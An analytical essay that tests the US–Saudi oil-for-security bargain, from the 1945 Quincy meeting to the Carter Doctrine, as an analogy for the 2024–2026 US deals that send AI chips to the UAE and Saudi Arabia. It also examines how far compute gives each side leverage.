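# The US–Saudi oil-for-security bargain as an analogy for Gulf AI chip deals

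## The original bargain and what was actually agreed

The oil-for-security bargain is the idea that the Gulf monarchies kept oil flowing and the United States protected them in return. It is usually traced to 14 February 1945, when President Franklin Roosevelt met King Abdulaziz ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia aboard the cruiser USS Quincy in the Suez Canal. Since 2024, commentators have applied the idea to deals in which the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia get American AI chips and offer investment, distance from China and security cooperation. These chips are processors built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series. Sending a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip, to a foreign buyer requires the US government's permission, called an export license. The comparison with oil also appears in the official declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group of states formed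 in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Its prologue says that oil and steel drove the twentieth century and that "the 21st century runs on compute and the minerals that feed it". Compute is the processing capacity that AI needs, made up of chips, data centers and power. Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin quote the declaration in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* (2026), and argue that compute, like oil, will tie Washington to the Gulf more tightly than Washington acknowledges in its current doctrine.

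How much the comparison explains depends on what the older bargain was. The signed record of the Quincy meeting contains no such bargain.

### The Quincy meeting

William Eddy, the American minister to Saudi Arabia, interpreted at the meeting. He and Yusuf Yassin, the Saudi deputy foreign minister, drew up the record in English and Arabic. The king signed the Arabic text the same day, and Roosevelt signed the English one the next day at Alexandria, according to the State Department's note to Eddy and Yassin's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1945).

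The full text, in the U.S. State Department's *Roosevelt-Ibn Saud meeting (2-14-45)* (1945), has three sections. The longest concerns Jewish refugees and Palestine. Roosevelt asked for the king's advice about Jews driven from their homes in Europe. The king answered that they should return to the countries they came from or receive land in the Axis states, and that Arabs would rather die than yield their lands. Roosevelt assured him that he "would do nothing to assist the Jews against the Arabs", but added that he was speaking of his own policy as president, since he could not prevent speeches in Congress or articles in the press. The second section covers Syria and Lebanon, where France was resisting independence. Roosevelt said that if France blocked it, the United States would give the two countries all possible support short of force. In the last section, on farming, Roosevelt recommended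 irrigation, tree planting and water power, and the king replied that he could feel no enthusiasm for developing his country if Jews were to inherit the prosperity.

Oil appears nowhere in the memorandum. Nor does any undertaking to defend Saudi Arabia.

The signed summary may not cover everything the two men discussed over several hours, including lunch, but the other accounts do not fill the gap. The French historian Henry Laurens compared three published versions, from 1948, 1954 and 1969, and found that they give essentially the same information. In *Washington, Riyadh and the legend of the Quincy Pact* (2016), he calls the pact an urban legend and reports no written trace of any discussion of oil on board. The pact's supposed terms include a sixty-year oil concession due for renewal in 2005. Laurens suspects that this detail comes from a 2005 meeting between George W. Bush and Crown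 Prince Abdullah, whose joint statement recalled the Quincy meeting sixty years earlier.

Laurens explains the silence by saying that the two governments had nothing to settle. Standard Oil of California had won the Saudi concession, the right to look for oil and produce it, in 1933. The United States then had no official diplomatic representation in the kingdom, according to an article excerpted by the History News Network. The king preferred an American firm because the Americans were far away and had no colonial ambitions in Arabia, according to Brookings' *Beyond Petroleum*, a review of Rachel Bronson's history of the relationship. The company found oil in 1938, and its local subsidiary took the name Aramco in 1944. During the war Washington considered buying a majority stake in the subsidiary, but the other large oil companies objected. The oil side of the later formula was therefore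 a commercial contract between a king and a California company, and it was twelve years old by the time of the Quincy meeting.

Many accounts still treat the meeting as the moment when the two countries agreed to exchange oil for security. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing a report on US–Saudi ties, dates the relationship to the Quincy and describes one side as seeking steady oil and the other as seeking security. Bruce Riedel makes the fullest case in Brookings' *FDR and Ibn Saud, 1744 to 1953* (2017), writing that Roosevelt came to trade American security guarantees for access to Saudi oil and that the two men agreed on it. The motives are easy to document. The war had shown how much fuel modern armies burn, and American experts already expected vast Saudi reserves. The king was nearly bankrupt and feared the Hashemites, the rival dynasty that ruled Iraq and Jordan and had lost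 Mecca and Medina to him. But in Riedel's account of the conversation, the two men discuss Palestine, Syria and Lebanon, and he quotes neither of them on oil, so he seems to have inferred the bargain from what each side needed.

The king did receive Roosevelt's promise about Palestine. Roosevelt repeated it in writing on 5 April 1945, in *President Roosevelt to the King of Saudi Arabia*, again in his capacity as head of the executive branch. He died a week later, and his successor, Harry Truman, did not keep the promise.

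### A practice without a treaty

A security guarantee is one state's promise to defend another, in any form from a binding treaty to a letter or a statement. In the decades after 1945 Saudi Arabia got letters, statements, weapons and at times American troops, but no treaty that obliged the United States to fight for it.

The first military asset to change hands was an airfield at Dhahran, on the Gulf coast. Laurens argues that this was the pressing question of early 1945, when the United States wanted a base there partly because it expected to move armies from Europe to the war against Japan. The U.S. State Department's 1945 file, *Extension of financial and economic assistance by the United States*, groups the airfield with proposals for a military mission and financial aid. Riedel puts American wartime aid to the kingdom at almost $100 million. In the months after the Quincy meeting, Washington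 also committed to stay out of Saudi domestic affairs. This was a loose trade of land for an airfield in return for money and political backing, and the United States had not yet promised to defend the kingdom.

In January 1947, Crown Prince Saud visited Washington and asked whether the kingdom could depend on full American support if the Hashemites formed a coalition against it. Henderson's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1947) records the reply that US policy "unqualifiedly" supported Saudi independence and territorial integrity, and that the king could count on full and active support "in the United Nations". Secretary of State James Byrnes added that if the king heard of a specific threat, he could tell Washington, which would make inquiries.

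Truman went further in *President Truman to King Abdul Aziz Ibn Saud of Saudi Arabia*, a letter he signed on 31 October 1950. He wrote that any threat to the kingdom would be "a matter of immediate concern to the United States", without saying what the United States would do about it. The State Department prepared the letter for a new ambassador, Raymond Hare, to hand over before he began negotiating the renewal of the Dhahran airfield agreement, and it told Hare to let the king know that he could use the letter publicly. At that moment, Washington wanted continued use of the airfield in return. The letter praises the king as an ally against "the godless forces of Communism" but does not mention oil.

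In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, the United States airlifted arms to Israel, and Arab producers, including Saudi Arabia, announced an embargo on oil shipments to the United States. Yet according to Pacific Standard's *The Inconvenient Alliance*, Prince Fahd, then interior minister and later king, showed film of the airlift to his security officers and told them that the Americans were "the only ones capable of saving us in this manner".

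The U.S. State Department's *Saudi Arabia*, a set of summaries of its papers from 1973 and 1974, records Washington's response. In November 1973 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, warned Fahd that a continuing boycott would make it hard for the United States to be helpful in the Arab–Israeli negotiations. He later refused even to let an American labor economist visit Riyadh until the embargo ended. Yet in early March 1974, with the embargo still in force, he sent his ambassador instructions for quickly creating joint US–Saudi commissions. The political scientist Paul Musgrave recounts in *An Unconventional Alliance* (2021), a review of Victor McFarland's history of the alliance, that James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, suggested the United States consider invading Saudi Arabia, and that Kissinger commented, "He is insane". Musgrave concludes that the crisis drove the two governments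 closer together.

Kissinger and Fahd signed the resulting agreement on 8 June 1974. It set up one commission for economic cooperation and another for Saudi Arabia's military needs. American officials hoped it would encourage the Saudis to produce more oil, according to Ultimate70s' *Saturday June 8, 1974* (1974), a digest of that day's news from the New York Times. But the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the visit records Kissinger saying, in a meeting with Fahd, that its purpose was "not primarily to discuss oil policy" and that he had no specific proposals on energy. He called Saudi security central to that of the Middle East, and said the United States would never be indifferent to pressure on the kingdom from the north or the south. He offered help with industry, investment, farming, technical training, research and the transfer of technology. That list is much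 closer to the recent AI deals than anything in the Quincy memorandum. The economic commission never lived up to its promise, in Musgrave's judgment, though it placed hundreds of American advisers in the Saudi government.

The broadest American commitment came in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use "any means necessary" to stop a hostile outside power from gaining control of the Persian Gulf region. This became known as the Carter Doctrine. Ronald Reagan extended it to Saudi Arabia's "internal stability", as the political scientist Robert Vitalis recounts in an essay for Jadaliyya, an online magazine on the Middle East. Both declarations were unilateral. They stated an American interest but did not require Saudi Arabia to sign anything or supply a particular quantity of oil.

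The United States acted on that interest in August 1990, when Iraq seized Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush sent hundreds of thousands of troops to Saudi Arabia, and in 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. The kingdom provided the bases, but Musgrave notes that the deployment hurt the monarchy politically by destroying its claim that it needed no outside protector. The intervention is the best evidence that US protection was real, though no treaty required it.

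The attack of September 2019 suggests the opposite. Drone strikes on two oil processing plants knocked out nearly half of Saudi production, as Yacoubian and Zabin recount. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed responsibility, and Washington blamed Iran. President Donald Trump sent more troops and air defenses to the kingdom but did not order a military strike on Iran. In the spring of 2020, with oil prices collapsing, Trump pressed Riyadh to cut its output, using the possible withdrawal of American troops and Patriot anti-missile batteries as leverage. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other producers then agreed to cut just under 10 million barrels a day, about a tenth of world output. Responsible Statecraft (2020), a magazine that favors fewer American military commitments, says the pressure very likely sped up the agreement. If so, the United States used its protection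 to obtain less oil, the reverse of what the formula predicts.

### The historians' dispute

Laurens denies that a pact existed in 1945 but accepts that Truman's letter gave a guarantee. Vitalis, whose book *Oilcraft* (2020) likens beliefs about oil to witchcraft, rejects the whole idea and calls the deal "a wholly imaginary bargain struck in 1945".

Vitalis's argument is mainly economic. In a market with many buyers and sellers, anyone who can pay gets oil. Producers cannot cut off one country without cutting off everyone, and no state has ever preferred to leave its oil in the ground rather than sell it. Troops in the Gulf therefore do not secure the supply, because nobody can cut it off. His main example is the embargo. By his figures, the United States lost about 5 percent of its pre-boycott volume for a few months, and he blames the lines at gas stations on American price controls and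 rationing. He argues that the Saudis and their friends in Washington promoted the oil-for-security story after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the kingdom needed a defense because fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudi.

The dating seems right for the slogan, but the thinking behind it may well be older. In a 1945 draft memorandum for Truman, a State Department official called Saudi oil "a stupendous source of strategic power." Vitalis fairly objects that historians treat this draft as settled policy. Officials' hopes for the 1974 agreement are stronger evidence, because they linked a military and economic package to Saudi oil output a generation before 2001.

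A review in H-Soz-Kult (2022), a German historians' forum, raises a different objection, that even if oil was never scarce, policymakers may have believed it was and acted accordingly. Vitalis quotes the economist Morris Adelman's point that the shortage was a fiction but belief in a fiction is a fact, yet the reviewer complains that he then mostly ignores what people at the time said they believed. Vitalis does concede in *Oilcraft* that policymakers may at times have acted on fears of scarcity. He concedes more in VanSise's *Interview with Dr. Robert "Bob" Vitalis*, where he traces the Carter Doctrine to the fear of one of Carter's advisers, Samuel Huntington, that the Soviets would take the Gulf's oil and use it to split Western Europe from the United States. Vitalis thinks the fear was baseless, but it helped produce a commitment that outlasted the Soviet Union. That effect matters more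 for judging what the two governments did for each other than whether Adelman was right about markets.

McFarland's *Oil Powers* (2020) takes a position between the two. It argues that the alliance grew out of networks of contractors, arms dealers, investors and officials, and that American energy demand and Saudi reserves did not make it inevitable. The alliance deepened in the 1970s because a richer Saudi Arabia could offer more investment, export orders, and money that presidents could use for anti-communist causes without asking Congress. American planners worried less about their own country's oil supply than about that of Western Europe and Japan. McFarland agrees with Vitalis that nobody simply swapped oil for security. But he holds that the two countries were "obviously allies" by any common-sense definition, with or without a treaty, and the deployment of 1990 is difficult to explain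 otherwise.

Bronson argues that a shared fear of the Soviet Union was a major reason the United States and Saudi Arabia were close, and Truman's letter supports this view. In an article that also ran as Dawn's *Five myths about US-Saudi ties*, she points out that Washington's relations with Riyadh have looked more like its friendships with oil-poor Jordan, Egypt and Israel than like its quarrels with oil-rich Libya and Iran. Oil alone would not explain that pattern. The Brookings reviewer of her book infers from her argument that, with communism gone, the partnership has become more of a marriage of convenience.

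This evidence best supports reading the bargain as a later summary of a working alliance that both governments kept renegotiating. A comparison with the AI deals therefore has to establish three things. The first is what each side provides, since the Saudis supplied airfields, capital and anti-communist funding as well as oil, and the Americans supplied technical help as well as arms. The second is what each side can withhold, and what it would lose by doing so. Arab producers could announce an embargo but could not keep oil from reaching the United States through the market, whereas an advanced chip needs an export license before it leaves the country. The third is how firm the protection is when it rests on letters, doctrines and the judgment of whoever is president. The Gulf states faced that question directly in the 2026 war with Iran.

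## What each side gives in the AI deals

The AI deals are easier to analyze than the older bargain because companies and agencies have published many of the terms. These terms vary in force, from regulations and contracts to announcements, and one of the most quoted numbers comes only from unnamed sources.

### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, the UAE's main AI company, for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, which was chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft would therefore get much of its money back in fees, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024).

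Washington wanted G42 to break with China. In 2023 the company reached an understanding with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, that it would reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). That account relies on people familiar with the talks, but G42's public actions are consistent with it. In late 2023 the company announced that it was cutting ties with its Chinese suppliers. It then sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. L'Orient Today, citing a CSIS report, describes workers dismantling the equipment in front of Microsoft officials. Fortune (2024) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with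 both sides". Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the Microsoft deal a "positive development" because it had pushed Huawei out.

The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a binding contract between private companies, drawn up in consultation with both governments. Microsoft explained in November 2025 that it commits them to meet or exceed American standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks.

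In return, the United States cleared advanced chips for export to the UAE under the deal in December 2024, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), although a House committee had found that G42 had "extensive ties" to Chinese firms involved in surveillance and military research. Microsoft puts its total under Biden-era licenses at the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips. In September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of newer GB300s. One GB300 does the work of several A100s, which date from 2020, so the second batch contains far fewer than 60,400 physical chips.

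Those chips are in Microsoft's own data centers, and Microsoft is paying for them. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029, including the stake in G42 and more than $10 billion on data centers. It says it did not raise this money in the UAE. In the earliest deal, then, both the chips and the capital went from the United States to the Gulf. The UAE's side gave up its Chinese suppliers, accepted American security rules and became a large cloud customer.

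### The May 2025 framework

The next deal, between governments, was far bigger. On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus is the largest such deployment outside the United States, and G42 leads a consortium with American partners.

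The accompanying text, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, sets out joint commitments. The United States promises to "facilitate" deeper cooperation, including the data center, and the project must meet American security standards. The two governments also agree to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the United States, in a passage quoted in Middle East AI News' *UAE-US to launch AI cluster with 5GW data centre in Abu Dhabi*.

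The White House said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and guard against diversion, in which chips or remote access to them pass to users the license does not allow. The UAE would also build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Taken literally, this would require the UAE to fund 5 gigawatts in America to get its 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi. The National (2025) also cites a $1.4 trillion UAE investment framework for AI infrastructure in the United States. Neither the framework nor the White House statement gives a schedule for these official promises.

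The number of chips is even less certain. Reuters' unnamed sources said the UAE could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, and Middle East AI News relayed reports that G42 would get 20 percent of them. Official statements give the campus's size in gigawatts. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that 5 gigawatts could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (The National, 2025). Five years of imports at the reported rate would also total 2.5 million, so the quota is at least plausible for a campus of that size.

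G42 is to build Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) lists Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as the other partners in the campus and gives a target of 200 megawatts in 2026. The UAE Embassy has since raised that target to 500 megawatts in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The same source reports that Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, confirmed in May 2026, a year after the announcement, that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

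Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argued against the exchange. They said that moving so many chips to data centers in a "conflict-prone region" would be a major, avoidable mistake and hard to reverse. The National presents the $1.4 trillion framework for investment in the US as the UAE's answer to such worries. But that investment does not protect data centers in Abu Dhabi.

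### HUMAIN and the approvals of November 2025

Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN, its state-backed AI company, on 12 May 2025, the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. Nvidia then announced that it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips for a first phase. The full plan was for 500 megawatts of data centers, with several hundred thousand chips over five years. AMD, a rival chipmaker, announced a plan with HUMAIN to invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts, and Amazon announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion. Nvidia and AMD needed export licenses before they could deliver any chips.

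The Saudi government's main contribution was a promise to invest in the United States. The White House valued this promise at $600 billion in May 2025 and at almost $1 trillion that November, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington. During that visit, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI, under which the kingdom would get American systems and protect the technology from foreign influence.

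On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department announced that G42 and HUMAIN could each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the licenses. The limit was about twice the first phase that Nvidia had described for HUMAIN and about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that press reports had implied for G42. Unlike the larger numbers, these approvals had legal force. They put the two companies on an equal footing that lasted less than eight months.

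### The rule of 10 July 2026

American export regulations sort countries into groups. Group A includes close partners, and Group D includes countries that Washington considers risky for particular kinds of technology. Until July 2026 the UAE was in two of the D groups, D:3 for chemical and biological items and D:4 for missile technology. Exporters could not use the usual exception for temporary exports to send a drone controlled as missile technology to a trade show there. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July. It removed the UAE from both D groups and added it to A:5, whose members can receive many sensitive goods without individual licenses.

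The most advanced AI chips officially need a license for every destination in the world, but the Bureau enforces this only for countries in certain D groups, including D:4, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or a few other countries, wherever they operate. Taking the UAE out of D:4 would therefore have freed almost every buyer there from chip licensing, but the Bureau kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients on a new list. It did something similar with Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception that covers some military items, satellites and industrial technology.

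| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other sensitive items under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | Eligible |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license needed until 6 April 2027 | Not eligible |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license needed | Eligible |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company | License needed, but the Bureau intends to review applications favorably | Not eligible |
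| State-owned corporations, government contractors and other companies not on the list | License needed | Not eligible |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply. A company can ask the Bureau to add it to the list, and the secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Bureau expects the rule to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year. But a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, so that figure may greatly understate the benefit to the UAE.

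The exemption for G42 and Core42 lasts 270 days. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau writes that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply for approval like anyone else. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. It could mean moving the headquarters, reincorporating in an American state or selling a controlling stake to Americans. Those would be very different concessions for a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. The regulation itself is stricter than the explanation, because the exemption expires automatically on that date unless the Bureau issues a further notice. Even a company that had become American would therefore seem to need the Bureau to act.

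In the Federal Register, the Bureau says one reason for the upgrade is that the UAE "played a key role" in serving American interests in Operation Epic Fury, the US military's name for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. The Bureau also cites the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its export controls, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". That figure is so close to the size of the UAE's pledges that it probably includes money promised but not yet spent. Freifeld (2026), in the Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, also connected the rule to the UAE's growing part in Washington's Iran strategy, and said the rule would bring revenue to American technology companies.

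*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release accompanying the rule, says the UAE "has reaffirmed its commitment to the investment commitments in the framework", including matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The regulation does not make the exemptions depend on that investment, which is still a political promise. The American side of the exchange is now law, though the Bureau issued it without public comment and could presumably change it the same way. The deadline for G42 and Core42 gives Washington a date to review how much of the promised investment the UAE has made.

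The rule may also make it easier to invest in the United States. Foreign investors in sensitive American technology often have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews such deals for security risks. Morgan Lewis notes that eligibility for STA can remove this duty in some cases. Under the current list, only the UAE government would benefit, since G42 and Core42 are not eligible.

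The July rule does not mention Saudi Arabia, which stayed in group D:4, where it had been when HUMAIN received its approval in 2025. HUMAIN therefore still needed licenses for advanced chips, while G42 did not. Saudi Arabia was at the center of the original bargain but is behind the smaller UAE in the new one, even though the two countries pledged similar amounts of investment. The UAE had a head start, since G42 began removing Chinese equipment more than a year before HUMAIN existed, and the Bureau credits the UAE with help in the war. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to serve as the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf states.

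### The direction of the exchange

The AI deals reverse the oil-for-security formula, since the United States now supplies the strategic good, chips. In exchange, the Gulf states provide capital, sites and electricity for data centers, and they distance themselves from China. The UAE also provides military help, which the July rule treats as a reason for easier access to chips and arms.

Parts of this exchange have precedents in the Dhahran airfield and Kissinger's 1974 offer of technology. If G42's share is 20 percent, as reported, most of the chips would go to other buyers, presumably mostly American companies running their own data centers on Emirati land. That ownership arrangement would resemble the early Saudi oil concession. But Saudi Arabia later bought out Aramco's American owners, completing the purchase in 1980, whereas the July rule puts pressure on two Emirati companies to become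 American.

A less flattering explanation of the UAE's terms involves money that went to the president's family. In September 2025 the New York Times reported that MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company partly owned by the Trump family. World Liberty had announced this two weeks before the May 2025 framework. The Times found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. The White House denied any conflict of interest and said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children. World Liberty denied any connection with chips.

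The timing and the people involved make the allegation serious, especially as the July rule provides for favorable treatment of MGX by name. But the Biden administration had already begun licensing chips for the UAE in exchange for G42's break with China, and HUMAIN received the same quantity as G42 in November 2025. The head of G42 reportedly had a financial tie to President Trump's family while his administration was setting the terms, but the public evidence does not show that the payments changed them.

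### Pax Silica

Each of these deals is between the United States and a single Gulf state, but Pax Silica puts some of the same commitments into a group. Seven countries, none of them in the Gulf, signed its founding declaration, and the number had risen to 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. Qatar and the UAE joined in January. The Tech Capital reported that Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, told Reuters the two countries were moving from a security framework based on hydrocarbons to one shaped by "silicon statecraft". In *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026), Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote that her country was "all in on the United States" in AI.

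Saudi Arabia has also been slower to join Pax Silica. In January, Helberg said talks on Saudi membership were in the "early stages" (The National, 2026). In June, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) still did not list the kingdom as a member. Bahrain, Qatar and the UAE were among 35 countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunities that month (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*).

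On 15 November 2026 a smaller group of ten countries, including the UAE and Qatar but no other Gulf states, signed the San Francisco Declaration. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the signatories agree on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, including ports, energy networks and data systems. They also call for stronger enforcement of national rules that protect these from hostile access or control, and propose five working groups. The text does not name China, but its references to economic coercion and illicit technology transfers suggest that China is the concern. According to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), the declaration does not specify how governments will carry out these commitments. The State Department has said it intends to put $250 million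 into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent.

The declaration's line that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all" comes close to the language of an alliance. The commitments around it concern supply chains and the protection of technology, and none of those reported obliges the United States to defend the UAE or Qatar from attack.

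## Whether compute gives the leverage that oil gave

Comparisons between compute and oil often mix two claims. The first is that data centers in the Gulf will supply the world with computing as its wells supplied oil. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, says "Compute is the new oil" in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. In the Washington Examiner's *America holds the chips. The UAE intends to run the region’s AI*, an Emirati opinion writer calls compute the UAE's next resource after pearls and oil, one the country wants to produce and rent out to its region.

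The other claim is that American chips have replaced American protection as what Washington supplies on conditions and can cut off. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, argues that "the real why is leverage", because whoever is first to install its technology in the Gulf sets the standards and creates the dependencies. During the Biden administration, the policy researcher Tim Fist told Transformer, an AI news outlet, that giving chips to foreign data centers that met security conditions could lead to a "chips-for-peace-style" regime.

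Majid Jafar (2025) writes in *How the Gulf can power the AI revolution* that chips are the new oil and data centers are the new refineries. In this analogy, the Gulf imports the chips that take the place of oil.

The difference matters because it determines which side has leverage. Gulf governments have it if hosted compute plays the role of oil, since they can threaten to cut it off, while Washington has it if chips play the role of US protection, since it can threaten to withhold them.

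People who expect the Gulf to become a major host of AI data centers disagree about what it will get in return. In *For the Gulf States, Investment in AI Is Partly About U.S. Protection* (2026), published in Foreign Policy days before the war with Iran began, Steven Cook argued that hosting American AI is "the mother of all insurance policies". His precedent is Al Udeid, the air base that Qatar built in the mid-1990s to attract American forces. By 2003, the United States had moved most of its forces in Saudi Arabia there. Soliman largely disagrees in *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026). He argues that companies can duplicate data centers and move work between them, so the United States can benefit from Gulf compute without defending it as it defended oil. He calls the arrangement "compute-for-alignment" rather than "compute-for-security". But if customers can replace a Gulf data center that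 easily, Gulf states also have little leverage from threatening to close one.

### Several chokepoints

Yacoubian and Zabin also wrote just before the war. They find that oil and compute both need huge investment up front, which ties companies and governments together for years, and that both serve civilian economies and armed forces. The main difference is geographic, because compute depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centers, and no one can capture all of it in one place. So nobody can dominate it through an embargo, though anyone who controls a chokepoint can apply "far more limited and conditional" pressure. They expect "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on Washington for the technology.

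Soliman's primer offers a clue to which side would be more dependent. It describes compute in one place as "hierarchical and scarce" and in another as "increasingly redundant, scalable, and replicable". The first description fits advanced chips, which few companies can make, and the second fits the buildings that house them. By that reading, the United States controls the scarce part and the Gulf supplies the part that is easier to replace.

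The Biden administration shut off exports of advanced AI chips to the Gulf in late 2023, according to *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, a Foreign Policy article by Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy (2025). G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers around the same time, although the threat of penalties was also a factor. G42 could not easily reverse that concession, whereas the Arab producers of 1973 could not even keep oil from reaching the United States.

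### What a cutoff would do

Unlike oil, which is burned once, a chip keeps working for years after delivery. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) call the threat to end future export licenses Washington's strongest tool, because chips need replacing after three to five years.

A cutoff in chip supply takes effect slowly. Suppose a company buys the same number of chips each year, each chip lasts five years, and the fleet has reached a steady size. A one-year cutoff would leave four-fifths of the fleet running.

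| Length of cutoff | Share still running if chips last five years | Share still running if chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 80% | 67% |
| Two years | 60% | 33% |
| Three years | 40% | 0% |

An effective oil embargo stops the flow at once, and the buyer has only its stocks to live on.

Equal batches are a simplification, since newer chips are faster. If each year's batch had twice the computing power of the one before, the fleet would lose only about 3 percent of its power during a one-year cutoff. But it would end the year with less than half the power it would have had with the new batch. A cutoff would therefore do little harm to a government that runs routine services on its chips, but it would do a lot of harm to a company trying to train the most advanced models.

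The Gulf's chip fleet is also far from a steady size. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the region's data center pipeline as "still almost entirely at the design stage". Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that HUMAIN's latest agreement with Nvidia, from October 2026, covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts. That is between 1 and 2 percent of the more than 6 gigawatts the company plans. Washington can still keep most of the planned fleet from being built, but it will lose that option as chips arrive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly wrote in May 2025 that American leverage was probably at its highest for years to come.

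If Washington ordered it, American companies could end cloud services, access to AI models and technical support within days, much faster than chips wear out. The Abu Dhabi campus will use Oracle's cloud and a regional version of ChatGPT for government work, and HUMAIN relies on Amazon's cloud, according to the Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration*. Abu Dhabi already runs health care appointments, license renewals and car registrations through TAMM, which Yacoubian and Zabin describe as a collaboration between G42, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cutting off such services would feel much more like an oil embargo than a chip ban would. It would also hurt the American companies that sell them and give every other foreign government a reason to avoid them.

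Whether Washington would use these tools depends mostly on the president, because the executive branch issues the licenses. The July 2026 rule has set the licensing tool aside for the main buyers in the UAE, at least for now. Some members of Congress want tighter control. In November 2026 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, urged Congress to pass several chip-control bills, including the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, Hancock reports.

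### How much the United States needs the Gulf

Gulf governments could withhold electricity, sites and capital. Soliman estimates that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar are planning 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, out of the 200 to 300 gigawatts the world is rushing to build over the next five years. That would give the Gulf between 3 and 5 percent of the total, whereas Saudi Arabia alone produces about 9 percent of the world's crude oil.

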